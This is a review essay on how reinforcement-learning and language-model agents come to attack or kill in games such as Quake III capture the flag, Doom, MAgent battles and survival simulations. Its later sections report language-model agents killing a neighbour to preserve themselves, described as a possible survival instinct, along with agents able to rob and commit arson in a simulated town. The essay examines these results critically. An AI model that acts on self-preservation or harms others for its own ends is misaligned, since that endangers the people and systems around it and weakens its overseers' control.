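In capture the flag, unlike in sumo or boxing, a team could in principle win without hitting anyone, because only flags count. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play it in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter. The agents won more often than strong human players. Training adjusted how much reward each agent received for hitting an opponent, so the experiment gives some evidence about how much hitting opponents contributes to winning.

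### What a tag is worth

Each of the two teams has a flag at its base. A player scores a capture by touching the opposing team's flag, carrying it home and touching its own team's flag, which must be in place. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Every player carries a gadget equivalent to the game's railgun, a long-range weapon. A hit, which Jaderberg and colleagues call a "tag", sends the opponent back to its own base after a delay. The mechanics are still those of a shooter, although the researchers reduced the game's visual signs of violence and, as the news site Rappler noted, their paper does not use the word "shoot".

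Tagging an opponent doesn't add to the score directly, and its value depends largely on whether the opponent is carrying a flag. A tagged carrier drops the flag on the spot. If a player from the flag's own team touches it first, it returns to its base at once, but if a player from the other team does, that player can continue the capture. Since a team can't score while its own flag is away from base, tagging a carrier can both prevent an enemy capture and let the tagger's own team score. Tagging any other opponent only keeps them out of play while they respawn and travel back.

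With only two teams, no third party shares the benefit, unlike in the Neural MMO competitions.

### Thirty agents with their own rewards

The agents saw the game as images of 84 by 84 pixels and chose an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per match. With their discount factor of 0.99, a capture ten seconds away counted for about 22% as much as an immediate one, and a capture 30 seconds away for about 1%. At the start of a match, a reward for winning at the end therefore counted for almost nothing. Agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing useful.

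Jaderberg and colleagues therefore trained a population of 30 agents at two levels. At the inner level, each agent had its own rewards for 13 kinds of game event and used reinforcement learning to maximize its total reward. It played with and against other members of the population, usually ones of similar skill.

The outer level of training changed each agent's table of rewards. The training program periodically compared two agents, using their match results to estimate which would win. If one agent's estimated chance of winning was low enough, it copied the other's network, rewards and training settings. Each copied reward then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. A set of rewards spread if the agents using it won matches, regardless of how much internal reward they collected.

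The table lists the 13 events and the points Quake III awards for each by default. Some of the comparison agents used those points as their rewards.

| Event | Sign of the starting internal reward | Default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | Positive | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | Positive | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | Positive | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | Positive | 1 |
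| The agent picks up the flag | Positive | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | Positive | 1 |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | Positive | 0 |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | Negative | 0 |
| The agent is tagged, with or without the flag (two events) | Negative | 0 |

The researchers chose the sign of each reward and drew its starting size at random between 0.1 and 10, so tagging earned a reward from the first game. A 20% change can't make a positive number negative, so the outer process could make the reward for tagging very small but never turn it into a penalty.

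### The reward for tagging doubles

Each agent played about 450,000 games, more than four years of continuous play. Early in training, the agents' internal rewards gave a large relative weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the relative weights of the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. In describing this change, Jaderberg and colleagues do not distinguish between tagging flag carriers and tagging other opponents.

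This order makes sense because an agent that can't yet find the flag gains little from stopping rivals who can't find it either. Once both teams can capture flags, preventing enemy captures matters more. The agents' knowledge developed in a similar order. The researchers could read information about the bases and about picking up the flag from the activity of an agent's network before they could read information about tagging. Agents also defended their home base more often toward the end of training, consistent with the larger penalty for enemy captures.

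In the Gathering game, firing the beam was valuable only because it could bring the agent more apples later. In capture the flag, part of a tag's value came from an immediate reward for the tag itself, which the outer process had increased. This reward gives an agent a reason to tag even when tagging doesn't help its team, which matters when judging whether trained agents have aggressive dispositions.

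The doubling of the reward for tagging is limited evidence of tagging's value. A losing agent copied everything from the better one at once, so a high reward for tagging could have spread because an agent that was good at finding flags happened to have it. Four increases of 20% are enough to double a reward's weight, and the starting values already differed by up to a factor of 100. The experiments did not test a population with a fixed reward for tagging while the other rewards changed. They also do not show how many tags the agents made per game as the reward rose.

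There is better evidence that the learned rewards as a whole were useful. Jaderberg and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a version of the game without opponents, where they could only fetch flags. Agents trained in a population on the default points scored an average of 14 flags per match. Agents that differed only in having learned rewards scored 23. The full version, which also had a network working at two speeds, scored 37, not far below the 44 scored by agents trained only to fetch flags. Training against armed opponents had evidently not stopped the agents from going after flags when there was nobody to tag.

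### Waiting for the flag

To see what the agents did during matches, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second pieces. They described each piece by features such as the agent's distance from the bases, who was in view and whether anyone had just tagged an opponent. A program then sorted the pieces into 32 groups of similar behavior, and the researchers could recognize and name some of them.

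One of these was "opponent base camping", in which an agent waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Players of shooters often use "camping" differently, for lying in wait to kill, including where opponents respawn. If a teammate is already carrying the flag home, for instance, an agent that stays behind can take it again as soon as it reappears. Only agents with the two-speed network camped in the opponents' base, and they learned to do so early in training.

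The two kinds of camping could still overlap. On the indoor maps, players respawn in the same room as their flag, so an agent waiting for the flag was also standing where tagged opponents respawned, and it may well have tagged some of them. The paper does not report how often that happened, so base camping by itself is not evidence that the agents targeted respawning players.

Another behavior, following a teammate who had the flag, became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agents' mix of behaviors was closest to that of human players after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

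### Aim, reaction time and flags

Jaderberg and colleagues held a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents were better shots at close range, which may explain the difference.

| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Tag attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
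| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The reaction times cover only opponents within 1.5 map units. Humans did better than the agents at long range, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely.

Good aim was a real advantage for the agents, but not their only one. The researchers tested this by making some of the agents' successful shots fail, without letting the agents adapt. With accuracy reduced to about 40%, slightly below the human level, the agents won about 90% of matches, down from nearly 100% but still a higher rate than humans achieved. However, the opponents were scripted bots of medium skill, and at human accuracy the agents' average lead in flags was about the same as the humans'.

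A similar test of speed was less conclusive. Slowing the agents' successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds they won 85% of matches. The method could not slow them much further, so it never brought them down to human speed.

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an update published with the *Science* version of the paper, reports a stronger test using new agents trained to play with a 267-millisecond visual delay, comparable to human reaction times. Strong human players won only 21% of games against them. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did, but captured, picked up and recovered more flags.

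This suggests that the agents' advantage did not come from tagging more opponents. However, a tag count does not reflect timing. Tagging a flag carrier just before it scores helps a team far more than tagging a player who has just respawned, but each counts as one tag. The delayed agents may have timed their tags better.

The most successful human strategy was to avoid the agents. Two professional game testers practiced against a pair of the original agents on one complicated map, and after six hours they could win consistently. They had drawn maps of the routes the agents preferred and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed from game to game, they could no longer do this and won only 25% of games.

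The agents had trained on maps that changed every game, and Jaderberg and colleagues thought this had made them more adaptable. McKee and colleagues tested the idea in a simple grid version of the game, in which three hits from a beam remove a player for a set time. Agents that trained on more maps, up to 10,000, generally did better on unfamiliar ones. The study compared teams by wins and skill ratings, so it does not show whether more varied training made agents tag opponents more or less often.

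### Shooters in which kills are the score

Most other research on shooters uses games whose goal is killing. In a Doom deathmatch, a free-for-all, the score is kills minus suicides. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that was rewarded for kills and for picking up useful items, and penalized for losing health and using ammunition. The ammunition penalty discouraged it from firing at random. Because the agent was rewarded for kills, its combat was not emergent in any strong sense.

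Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski concluded in *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) that the best Doom agents still could not compete with humans. *TLeague* (2020) described a two-stage training process for eight-player Doom, in which the designers first disabled the fire action so that the agent could learn to find its way around the maze before it learned to fight.

*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applied the two-level method from capture the flag to one-on-one Doom duels. Eight agents received rewards for kills and new weapons and penalties for dying and losing armor. The outer level adjusted the size of these rewards according to which agents won. Winning a duel means outscoring the opponent, so both levels favored killing, unlike in capture the flag.

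The agents learned to use a rapid-fire gun at long range and to open a secret door to reach a more powerful weapon. In 100 matches against an agent that had trained only against scripted opponents, the best of them won 78, lost three and drew 19. Agents trained only against scripted opponents averaged 34.7 kills per duel against those opponents, who averaged 3.6. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the beaten agent had adapted too closely to one type of opponent. The outer level had also selected the two agents differently, the beaten one for its total kills and the winner for winning matches. The researchers still rated their agents below expert humans, who can locate an opponent by sound.

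An agent can also learn to shoot at opponents without any reward, by copying human players. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) describes a network trained on recorded human play, first from a large, uneven collection and then from a smaller set of expert games. The network reached the level of a casual human player.

### Language models in a last-survivor arena

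Language models already contain knowledge of shooter games and need only instructions to play them. *Will GPT-4 Run DOOM?* describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game and calls it worrying how easily the model could be made to shoot accurately without questioning the instruction.

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set such models against one another in a purpose-built shooter. In its competitive level, four agents fight in an arena 100 meters square until only one is left or five minutes have passed. About five hits kill an agent with full health. A toxic zone closes in from the edges and kills any agent that stays in it for about three seconds, so agents can't hide at the edge for long.

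Although the stated aim is to be the last survivor, the score depends mostly on kills:

score = 0.75 × (kills / 3) + 0.25 × (time survived / length of the match)

Each kill is worth 0.25, as much as surviving the whole match. An agent that hides until everyone else is dead scores 0.25, while one that kills a single rival and dies halfway through scores 0.375. The instructions in ROAR also encourage fighting. They tell each model that every character it sees is an opponent and add, "Engage them without hesitation." They also say that firing in the game harms nobody in the real world. The results therefore show how well the models could fight when told to, but they don't show whether the models would have chosen to fight.

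Wang and colleagues compared five models available in spring 2026, with extended reasoning switched off. When the game paused for each decision, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.82 in the competitive level. Survival contributes at most 0.25 to the score, so it must have killed at least 2.3 of its three rivals in an average match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.18, which it could have earned by surviving for 72% of the match without killing anyone. Its shooting accuracy across all of ROAR's levels was zero to two decimal places, but that doesn't show how hard it tried to hit anything.

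In real time, the game advanced one step every 40 milliseconds, even while the models were still generating their answers. Gemini's score fell to 0.54 and GPT-5.4's to 0.33. The scores of the three weaker models rose slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less dangerous opponents rather than better play.

The researchers also measured kills and survival times for several models that they ran on their own hardware, averaging over the competitive level and a similar level for teams of two. With a game step every 250 milliseconds, Qwen 3.5 27B averaged 0.76 kills and survived for 250 seconds. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B killed nobody and survived for 121 seconds. Killing rivals may have helped the larger model live longer, but the toxic zone, rather than rivals, may have killed the smaller one. By 121 seconds, the zone had come within about 40 meters of the center, close enough to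 kill an agent that had wandered near the edge.

To isolate the effect of slow reactions, Wang and colleagues also had Qwen 3.5 27B play against scripted bots and added a delay to each decision, on top of the model's usual response time of about 0.2 seconds.

| Added delay | Kills per match | Shooting accuracy | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 27% | 242 s |
| 0.25 s | 0.48 | 25% | 226 s |
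| 1 s | 0.08 | 14% | 195 s |
| 3 s | 0.00 | 7% | 136 s |

The accuracy figures also include shots at other targets in ROAR's remaining levels. Delay reduced kills much more than survival time. With one second of added delay, the model's kills fell by 87% but its survival time fell by only 19%, probably because an agent can use old information to walk away from a slowly closing zone but not to hit a moving opponent. With three seconds added, the same model, still instructed to attack, killed nobody.

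## Mass battles and predator-prey worlds

The last-survivor arena in ROAR holds four fighters. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simulator of the same name that can hold up to a million agents on a single server. It came with three sample games. In one game predators hunt prey, in another agents gather food, and in the third two armies fight. Agents try to kill one another in the army game because it rewards kills, and in the food game to get more to eat.

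### One network for a million agents

Agents in MAgent share a network whose size hardly depends on how many agents use it, and every agent's experience trains the same weights. Giving each of a million agents its own network would require a million sets of weights, each learning from only one agent's experience.

The drawback of a shared network is that two agents that see the same thing would normally do the same thing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained an identity code for each agent, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the agent's view. The network can learn to use the code so that one agent advances where another waits. The agents are still variations on one policy, so if thousands of them attack at close range, they are showing one learned habit rather than one that each agent discovered separately.

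### Enclosing prey and killing over food

In Pursuit, predators earn a reward for attacking prey, and prey lose reward when attacked. The designers gave no reward for surrounding prey, but predators learned to do it with nearby teammates, locking a prey in place, which let them collect the attack reward on every step. Immobilizing a prey earns predators more than killing it, because a dead prey would yield no further reward.

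In MAgent's Gathering, agents learned to rush for the food first, and when two came close, they tried to kill each other. Zheng and colleagues describe this briefly and give no kill counts, so it is unclear how often the agents fought or whether they fought more when food was scarce.

The reward settings show whether anyone paid for these kills. The original code is out of maintenance, and geek-ai's *MAgent*, its page on GitHub, directs users to MAgent2. Farama documents an option in MAgent2 that pays agents for killing a particular type of agent. But the rewards in Farama Foundation's *Gather*, the current version of the food game, include nothing for killing a rival:

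| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eating an item of food, which takes five hits | 5 |
| Each hit on food | 0.5 |
| Each attack, whatever the target | −0.1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Dying | −1 |

If these rewards add up, an item of food is worth about 7 points: 5 for eating it and a net 0.4 for each of the five hits. An attacker needs one hit to kill a rival and loses 0.1 points for it. Killing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the attacker's expected harvest by more than about a seventieth of an item, plus whatever the attacker could have gained by using that step to eat. Agents also have a defensive reason to strike first, since a rival within reach can kill them just as easily.

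Killing in this game is a means to an end, as in the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, although the 2017 settings may have differed from the current ones. The Farama Foundation predicts that agents will leave one another alone until food runs short, but Zheng and colleagues do not mention such a truce in their brief description.

### The price of a soldier in Battle

In Battle, two armies of identical soldiers try to destroy each other. Zheng and colleagues report that simple self-play taught them encirclement and guerrilla warfare. Here the rewards do pay for killing. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list the default values, which differ slightly from those in Farama Foundation's *Battle*:

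| Event | Yang and colleagues | Farama Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking an enemy | 0.2 | 0.1 (0.2 minus 0.1 for attacking) |
| Attacking an empty square | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Taking a hit | −0.1 | 0 |
| Dying | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Each move or step | −0.005 | −0.005 |

A soldier has 10 health points and loses 2 with each hit, so a kill takes at least five hits. On Farama Foundation's values, the hits and the kill together earn an army 5.5 points, while each soldier it loses costs 0.1. Ignoring missed attacks and the small charge per step, an army's total reward is:

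reward = 5.5 × kills − 0.1 × losses

An army could therefore lose up to 55 soldiers for every enemy it killed and still have a positive score. With Yang and colleagues' values, a kill earns 6 points and a loss subtracts 0.5 or 0.6, counting the hits that lead up to a death. The army would then break even at 10 to 12 losses per kill.

When each army kills one of the other's soldiers, both armies gain more than 5 points. If they stayed apart for a full game of 1,000 steps, every soldier would lose 5 points. The armies have opposite aims, but their rewards do not add up to zero, and both earn more by killing each other's soldiers than by staying apart.

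Soldiers may still learn to protect themselves, because a dead soldier earns nothing from later kills, and that loss can be far larger than the 0.1 penalty. The individual soldier bears the loss, since the Farama Foundation's environment rewards each soldier only for its own performance.

The health rules also help explain encirclement. Soldiers recover 0.1 health points per step, so a lone attacker needs six hits in a row to kill an enemy that five attackers can kill in one step.

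### Responding to the average neighbor

Large battles are hard to learn because the agents' actions can combine in so many ways. With 21 possible actions each, 64 soldiers have more than 10⁸⁴ joint actions. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with mean-field learning, a method named after an approximation in physics. Each agent learns how to respond to the average action of its neighbors:

Q(s, a, all neighbors' actions) ≈ Q(s, a, ā)

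Here Q is the estimated return, s is the situation, a is the agent's own action, and ā is the share of its neighbors taking each action. If three of four neighbors attack and one moves, ā is 75% attack and 25% move.

To justify the approximation, Yang and colleagues treat the value of an action as the average of its values against each neighbor separately. They write each neighbor's action as the average action plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so their direct effects cancel, and the remaining error is small if the value changes smoothly. During training, agents respond to the average, their responses change the average, and they respond again. Yang's team proves that this process settles into an equilibrium under strong assumptions, and in their experiments it also settled when those assumptions did not hold.

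Four methods each trained an army by self-play in battles of 64 against 64, and the armies then fought one another over 2,000 rounds. The soldiers quickly learned to chase enemies and cooperate to kill them. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat ordinary Q-learning, the method that Leibo and colleagues used. Both did better than the two actor-critic methods, which use one network to choose actions and another to judge them. The pattern was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

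Ren (2020) found almost the opposite in a larger test with the same rewards, described in *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Ren trained each method three times and ran about 136,000 games in which the armies started in separate camps, as in training, and another 100,000 or so in which the soldiers started scattered at random. Ren's own methods give some neighbors more weight than others. The table shows averages over the three training runs.

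| Method | Win rate, separate camps | Kills per loss | Win rate, scattered | Kills per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren's actor-critic | 74.7% | 1.33 | 93.9% | 1.99 |
| Ordinary actor-critic | 71.9% | 1.27 | 57.6% | 1.12 |
| Mean-field actor-critic | 69.1% | 1.24 | 46.0% | 1.01 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 35.6% | 0.78 | 6.6% | 0.53 |
| Ren's Q-learning | 25.5% | 0.81 | 69.3% | 1.12 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 21.0% | 0.72 | 22.6% | 0.64 |

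Mean-field Q-learning still beat ordinary Q-learning when the armies started in separate camps, but it came last when the soldiers started scattered. Averaging the neighbors' actions loses the information about which neighbor is doing what. This may matter much more when friends and enemies are mixed than when an army advances together. Ren was testing a competing method, but the weakness appeared in all three runs.

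Losses in Ren's battles were also heavy. Starting from separate camps, the best armies killed an average of between 61 and 62 of their 64 opponents per game and lost about 46 of their own soldiers. Even the weakest armies killed about 42. A small penalty for dying could explain such losses, but Ren did not vary the penalty, and armies that can win only by destroying each other might fight this way however large it was.

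*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) builds on the mean-field idea to plan for as many as 10,000 agents from recorded games, without further practice. The program starts with random noise and gradually refines it into plans 100 steps long. It first makes plans for a sample of agents, roughly the square root of the total, then copies and refines them until every agent has one. Each agent takes the first step of its plan, and the program plans again.

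Using recordings of half-trained armies, the method scored 75.8 in Battle with 1,000 agents, on a scale where random play scores 0 and fully trained armies score 100. The best competing method scored 68.4. When Li and colleagues removed the interaction between agents' plans, the score fell to 53.1. The rewards they list for Battle include 5 for a kill but no penalty for dying, so a high score does not mean that an army kept its soldiers alive.

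### Battle simulators in 2026

Newer simulators give researchers more control over the conditions of a fight. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents one in which users can change the terrain and units' health, speed and damage without rewriting the code. Units see only what is in front of them. They cannot select a target, and an attack hits any enemy in the area they are facing.

Two TABX scenarios illustrate how agents may come to avoid a fight they could win. An agent that enters the enemy's range keeps losing reward until it lands a hit, and landing a hit takes precision. Agents that explore at random therefore mostly lose reward when they approach. In one scenario, agents given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations began to win regularly after about 15 million steps. Without such a bonus, agents might keep their distance because they have never learned how much reward a successful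 attack brings.

Lee and colleagues also trained agents on varied units and tested them on new ones. Average win rates stayed below 50%, and the agents struggled most with changes in health. They warn that TABX does not model real combat and discourage readers from treating its results as evidence about military capability.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a contest between two teams of five specialized fighters, including a healer that cannot do damage. A kill earns one point, or two if the victim dies in the strip at its own end of the map. A team wins when it has at least 20 points and more than its opponent, and a game undecided after 300 steps is a draw. Dead fighters return in waves every five steps, and enemies cannot see or target them for the first three steps after they return.

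The designers chose these rules partly so that a team cannot take the lead and then hide. A losing team might still have a reason to hide, because a draw is worth 0 and a defeat −1. Double points for kills at home make hiding more dangerous, though not pointless.

After 40 million steps of training, the strongest learning method that Hawili and colleagues tested lost to all three scripted opponents. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them, although an expert human still beat the tournament winner. The score consists of kills, as in the Doom deathmatches, but the simulator also records up to 11,192 measures per game, including who did what to whom. Researchers could use these records to compare targets and losses as well as win rates, which the older battle papers mostly do not allow.

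Softmax's *Magent Battle* describes a port of Battle in which two AI policies each command an army of 81 soldiers. Every 20 steps, a commander gives one order to each of its nine squads, and a fixed program moves the soldiers. A commander can sacrifice a squad for the good of the army, whereas a soldier in the original game learns only from its own reward.

### When attacking pays more than eating

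Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, used MAgent for a game called jungle, in which agents can eat or attack one another. In the version described by *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), there are five agents for every three items of food. Eating earns 1 point and attacking another agent earns 2, but the victim loses 4. Suppose two neighbors both have food within reach. The table shows what the first receives in one step:

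| | Neighbor eats | Neighbor attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent eats** | 1 | −3 |
| **Agent attacks** | 2 | −2 |

Attacking earns an agent 1 point more than eating, whatever its neighbor does, yet both do better if both eat. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed and fear are equally strong. In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering, a similar dilemma arose from scarce apples and the time a rival spent out of play. In jungle, the designers wrote the dilemma directly into the rewards, so attacking would earn more even if there were food for everyone. Attack rates in this game are therefore weak evidence about the effects of scarcity.

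Most work on jungle aims to stop the attacks. Jiang and colleagues let neighboring agents exchange information and trained them to maximize the sum of everyone's returns, which each attack lowers by 2.

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents learn to pass part of their reward to their neighbors. If two agents each passed on a fraction w, one that attacked the other while it was eating would get 2(1 − w) − 3w, or 2 − 5w, compared with 1 if both ate. Attacking would therefore have no advantage once w reached a fifth. In the experiments, agents that learned how much to share got more reward than those trained by any other method. Some of the other agents still made sneak attacks. Agents trained with Jiang and colleagues' method did much better, but sometimes hesitated near the same food, apparently because they were wary of each other.

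*Q-MARL* (2025) includes a game with the same name but no reward for attacking. Agents receive 1 point for each step beside a food cell, and the food never runs out. They can still kill one another, but attacks would be instrumental, because agents could gain from them only by freeing a place beside the food or protecting themselves.

### Predators that breed and starve

In all these games the designers decide how many agents start. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) let populations rise and fall through births, hunting and starvation. Predators learn with one shared network, and each has an identity code of five numbers. They can move, turn, stand still, and join or leave a group, but they cannot attack one another.

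A predator starts with a health of 1 and loses 0.01 per step, so it starves after 100 steps without a meal. Eating restores health, and a predator can store as much food as it catches. Prey multiply at a fixed rate. Predators also breed, and the young of both appear at random places on the map.

To catch prey, a group must stay within a set distance of it and have enough members. If several groups qualify, the largest takes the prey and its members share it equally. A larger group wins more often, but each member gets a smaller share of each catch. Growing from two members to three cuts each share from a half to a third, so the original members eat as much as before only if the group catches at least one and a half times as many prey. Rivals can die from this competition without anyone attacking them. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, a group of three takes prey from a group of two, and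 one of the losers soon starves.

The main population experiment was much smaller than the paper's title suggests. It began with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, which Yang and colleagues compare to the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model in ecology. If p is the number of prey and q the number of predators, the model is:

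(1/p) dp/dt = α − βq

(1/q) dq/dt = δp − γ

Prey multiply at rate α and die more often when there are more predators. Predators die off at rate γ and multiply faster when there are more prey. These dynamics should make the predator population peak about a quarter of a cycle after the prey population. Yang and colleagues report this lag, but they also write that one population peaks when the other is at its lowest, which contradicts the first description because it implies a lag of half a cycle.

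The plotted cycles resemble the model's, but the fitted values match the simulation only loosely. The researchers set the prey's birth rate 67% higher in one run than in the other (0.01 versus 0.006), but the fitted value of α was only 28% higher (0.0086 versus 0.0067).

The predators' death rate is a larger problem. The fitted γ is about 0.001, which implies that about 90% of predators would still be alive after 100 steps without prey. In the simulation, a predator with no extra food stored would be dead by then. Stored food could explain some of the difference, but simulated predators starve after a delay that depends on their recent meals, while in the equations they die at a constant rate. The evidence supports cycles of the same general kind, but it doesn't show that the population follows these equations.

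Yang and colleagues also argue that the agents' intelligence is essential to the cycles. When they moved trained predators to the world with more births and switched off learning, the predators died out and the prey multiplied. With learning left on, the cycles returned. The old policy failed in the new world, where crowds of prey left predators little room to form groups. But cycles don't always require learning, since populations in the Lotka-Volterra equations cycle even though the predators never learn.

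The study's largest simulation was a separate test of grouping, with two million predators on a map of 10,000 by 10,000 squares. The researchers alternated between two kinds of prey: "sheep", which only a group could catch, and "rabbits", which a predator could catch alone. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when rabbits arrived and rose sharply again when sheep did. A population of 10,000 predators showed the same pattern.

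Yang and colleagues describe the predators as selfish when they hunt rabbits. But each predator also gains by joining a group when there are sheep, much as the wolves in Wolfpack gained by hunting together. The researchers made the predators immortal to keep their number fixed, so none could starve. The test therefore shows that agents adapt their alliances to the available food, but not what they would do if losing prey to a larger group could kill them.

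## Language-model agents in survival worlds

Most of the agents described so far began by acting at random and learned over many games whether to fight. Language-model agents don't learn this way. On each turn, a program describes the agent's situation in words and the model replies with an action. The model's weights don't change during the game, so any tendency to attack or share comes from the text its developers trained it on and from later training that shaped how it answers people.

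An attack by a language model is therefore harder to interpret. In Gathering, an agent fired its beam because firing had led to more apples. A language model can kill on its first turn, before it has experienced the results of killing. It may have worked out from the rules that killing is to its advantage, or it may be continuing a familiar story in which starving characters attack each other. The wording of the rules can also change its behavior, which can't happen with a network that sees only pixels. The models in ROAR had instructions to fight. In the studies below, the agents mostly choose for themselves whether to fight, though some prompts encourage conflict more than others.

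### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) places agents on a 30-by-30 grid modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and dies permanently if it runs out. Agents can send messages, give energy away, or use 150 units to reproduce. They can also kill a neighbor with a single attack and take its energy.

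The prompt sets no goal, not even survival, but it states that agents can "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". The reply form for every turn includes a line for naming a target.

In a larger world with up to 60 agents and plenty of energy sources, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce. The researchers then ran a much harsher test in which two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed put would last about 20 steps. It could roughly double that by killing its neighbor at once, but it would still starve unless food appeared. The agents could see only their surroundings, so they could not know that the world had no food.

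The researchers ran the test on eight models with the standard prompt, then again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. The table converts their percentages into numbers of trials.

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard | Trials with an attack, "game" | Trials with a gift, standard | Trials with a gift, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
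| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but their figures imply six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, including GPT-4o's 83.3% and 16.7%. The averages are also consistent with six trials. For example, GPT-4o made 0.5 gifts per trial in the game condition, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is what six trials produce if one contains three gifts and the others none.

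With so few trials, even the largest difference is uncertain. If the extra sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap as wide as five attacks versus one would still arise about 8% of the time. A model that never attacked in six trials could have a true attack rate above one third. The evidence on the two Claude models is somewhat firmer, since they made no attacks in 24 trials combined.

### How far the results support a "survival instinct"

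Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think models absorb from human writing. Some of the agents' explanations fit this reading. One wrote that it had to preserve its existence, then sent its victim the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The agents behaved similarly when the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording.

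But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy it needed to survive. The researchers also write that aggression appeared only in larger models and may grow as models improve, but their table doesn't support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second experiment makes a general survival instinct less plausible. The researchers told each agent to fetch treasure to the north and warned it that the only route crossed poison that would soon kill it. If one drive to stay alive explained both experiments, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o clearly fits that pattern, since it obeyed in every trial when the route was safe but in a third of trials when it crossed poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbor in half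 the earlier trials, obeyed every time despite the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, refused in two-thirds of trials.

The effect of the "game" sentence is also open to more than one reading. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflected real survival instincts because they became rare when the situation was only a game. However, a drive that one sentence can largely switch off may be no more than a response to how the situation is described. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often either way. (The text and the table disagree about Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text has its attacks disappearing under the standard prompt, the table under the game prompt.)

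The test shows that some models killed another agent without being instructed to survive or fight. None of the 2026 studies discussed below repeats the test with newer models.

### A town where violence is illegal

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days. They had more than 120 possible actions, lasting memories and a town hall where they could pass laws. The researchers built five copies of the town. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one town, and a mixture of the four ran the fifth.

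Agents could punch, threaten or rob one another and set fire to buildings. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, and each of these actions was labelled illegal or criminal in its description. None of these actions killed directly. An agent died only if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it, which required 70% support.

Crime could contribute to an agent's death, though no single crime caused one. Agents constantly lost energy and had to go home and spend credits to restore it. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by persuading the others that its work deserved a grant. A thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, which could leave the victim unable to recharge. A fire kept everyone out of a building for four hours.

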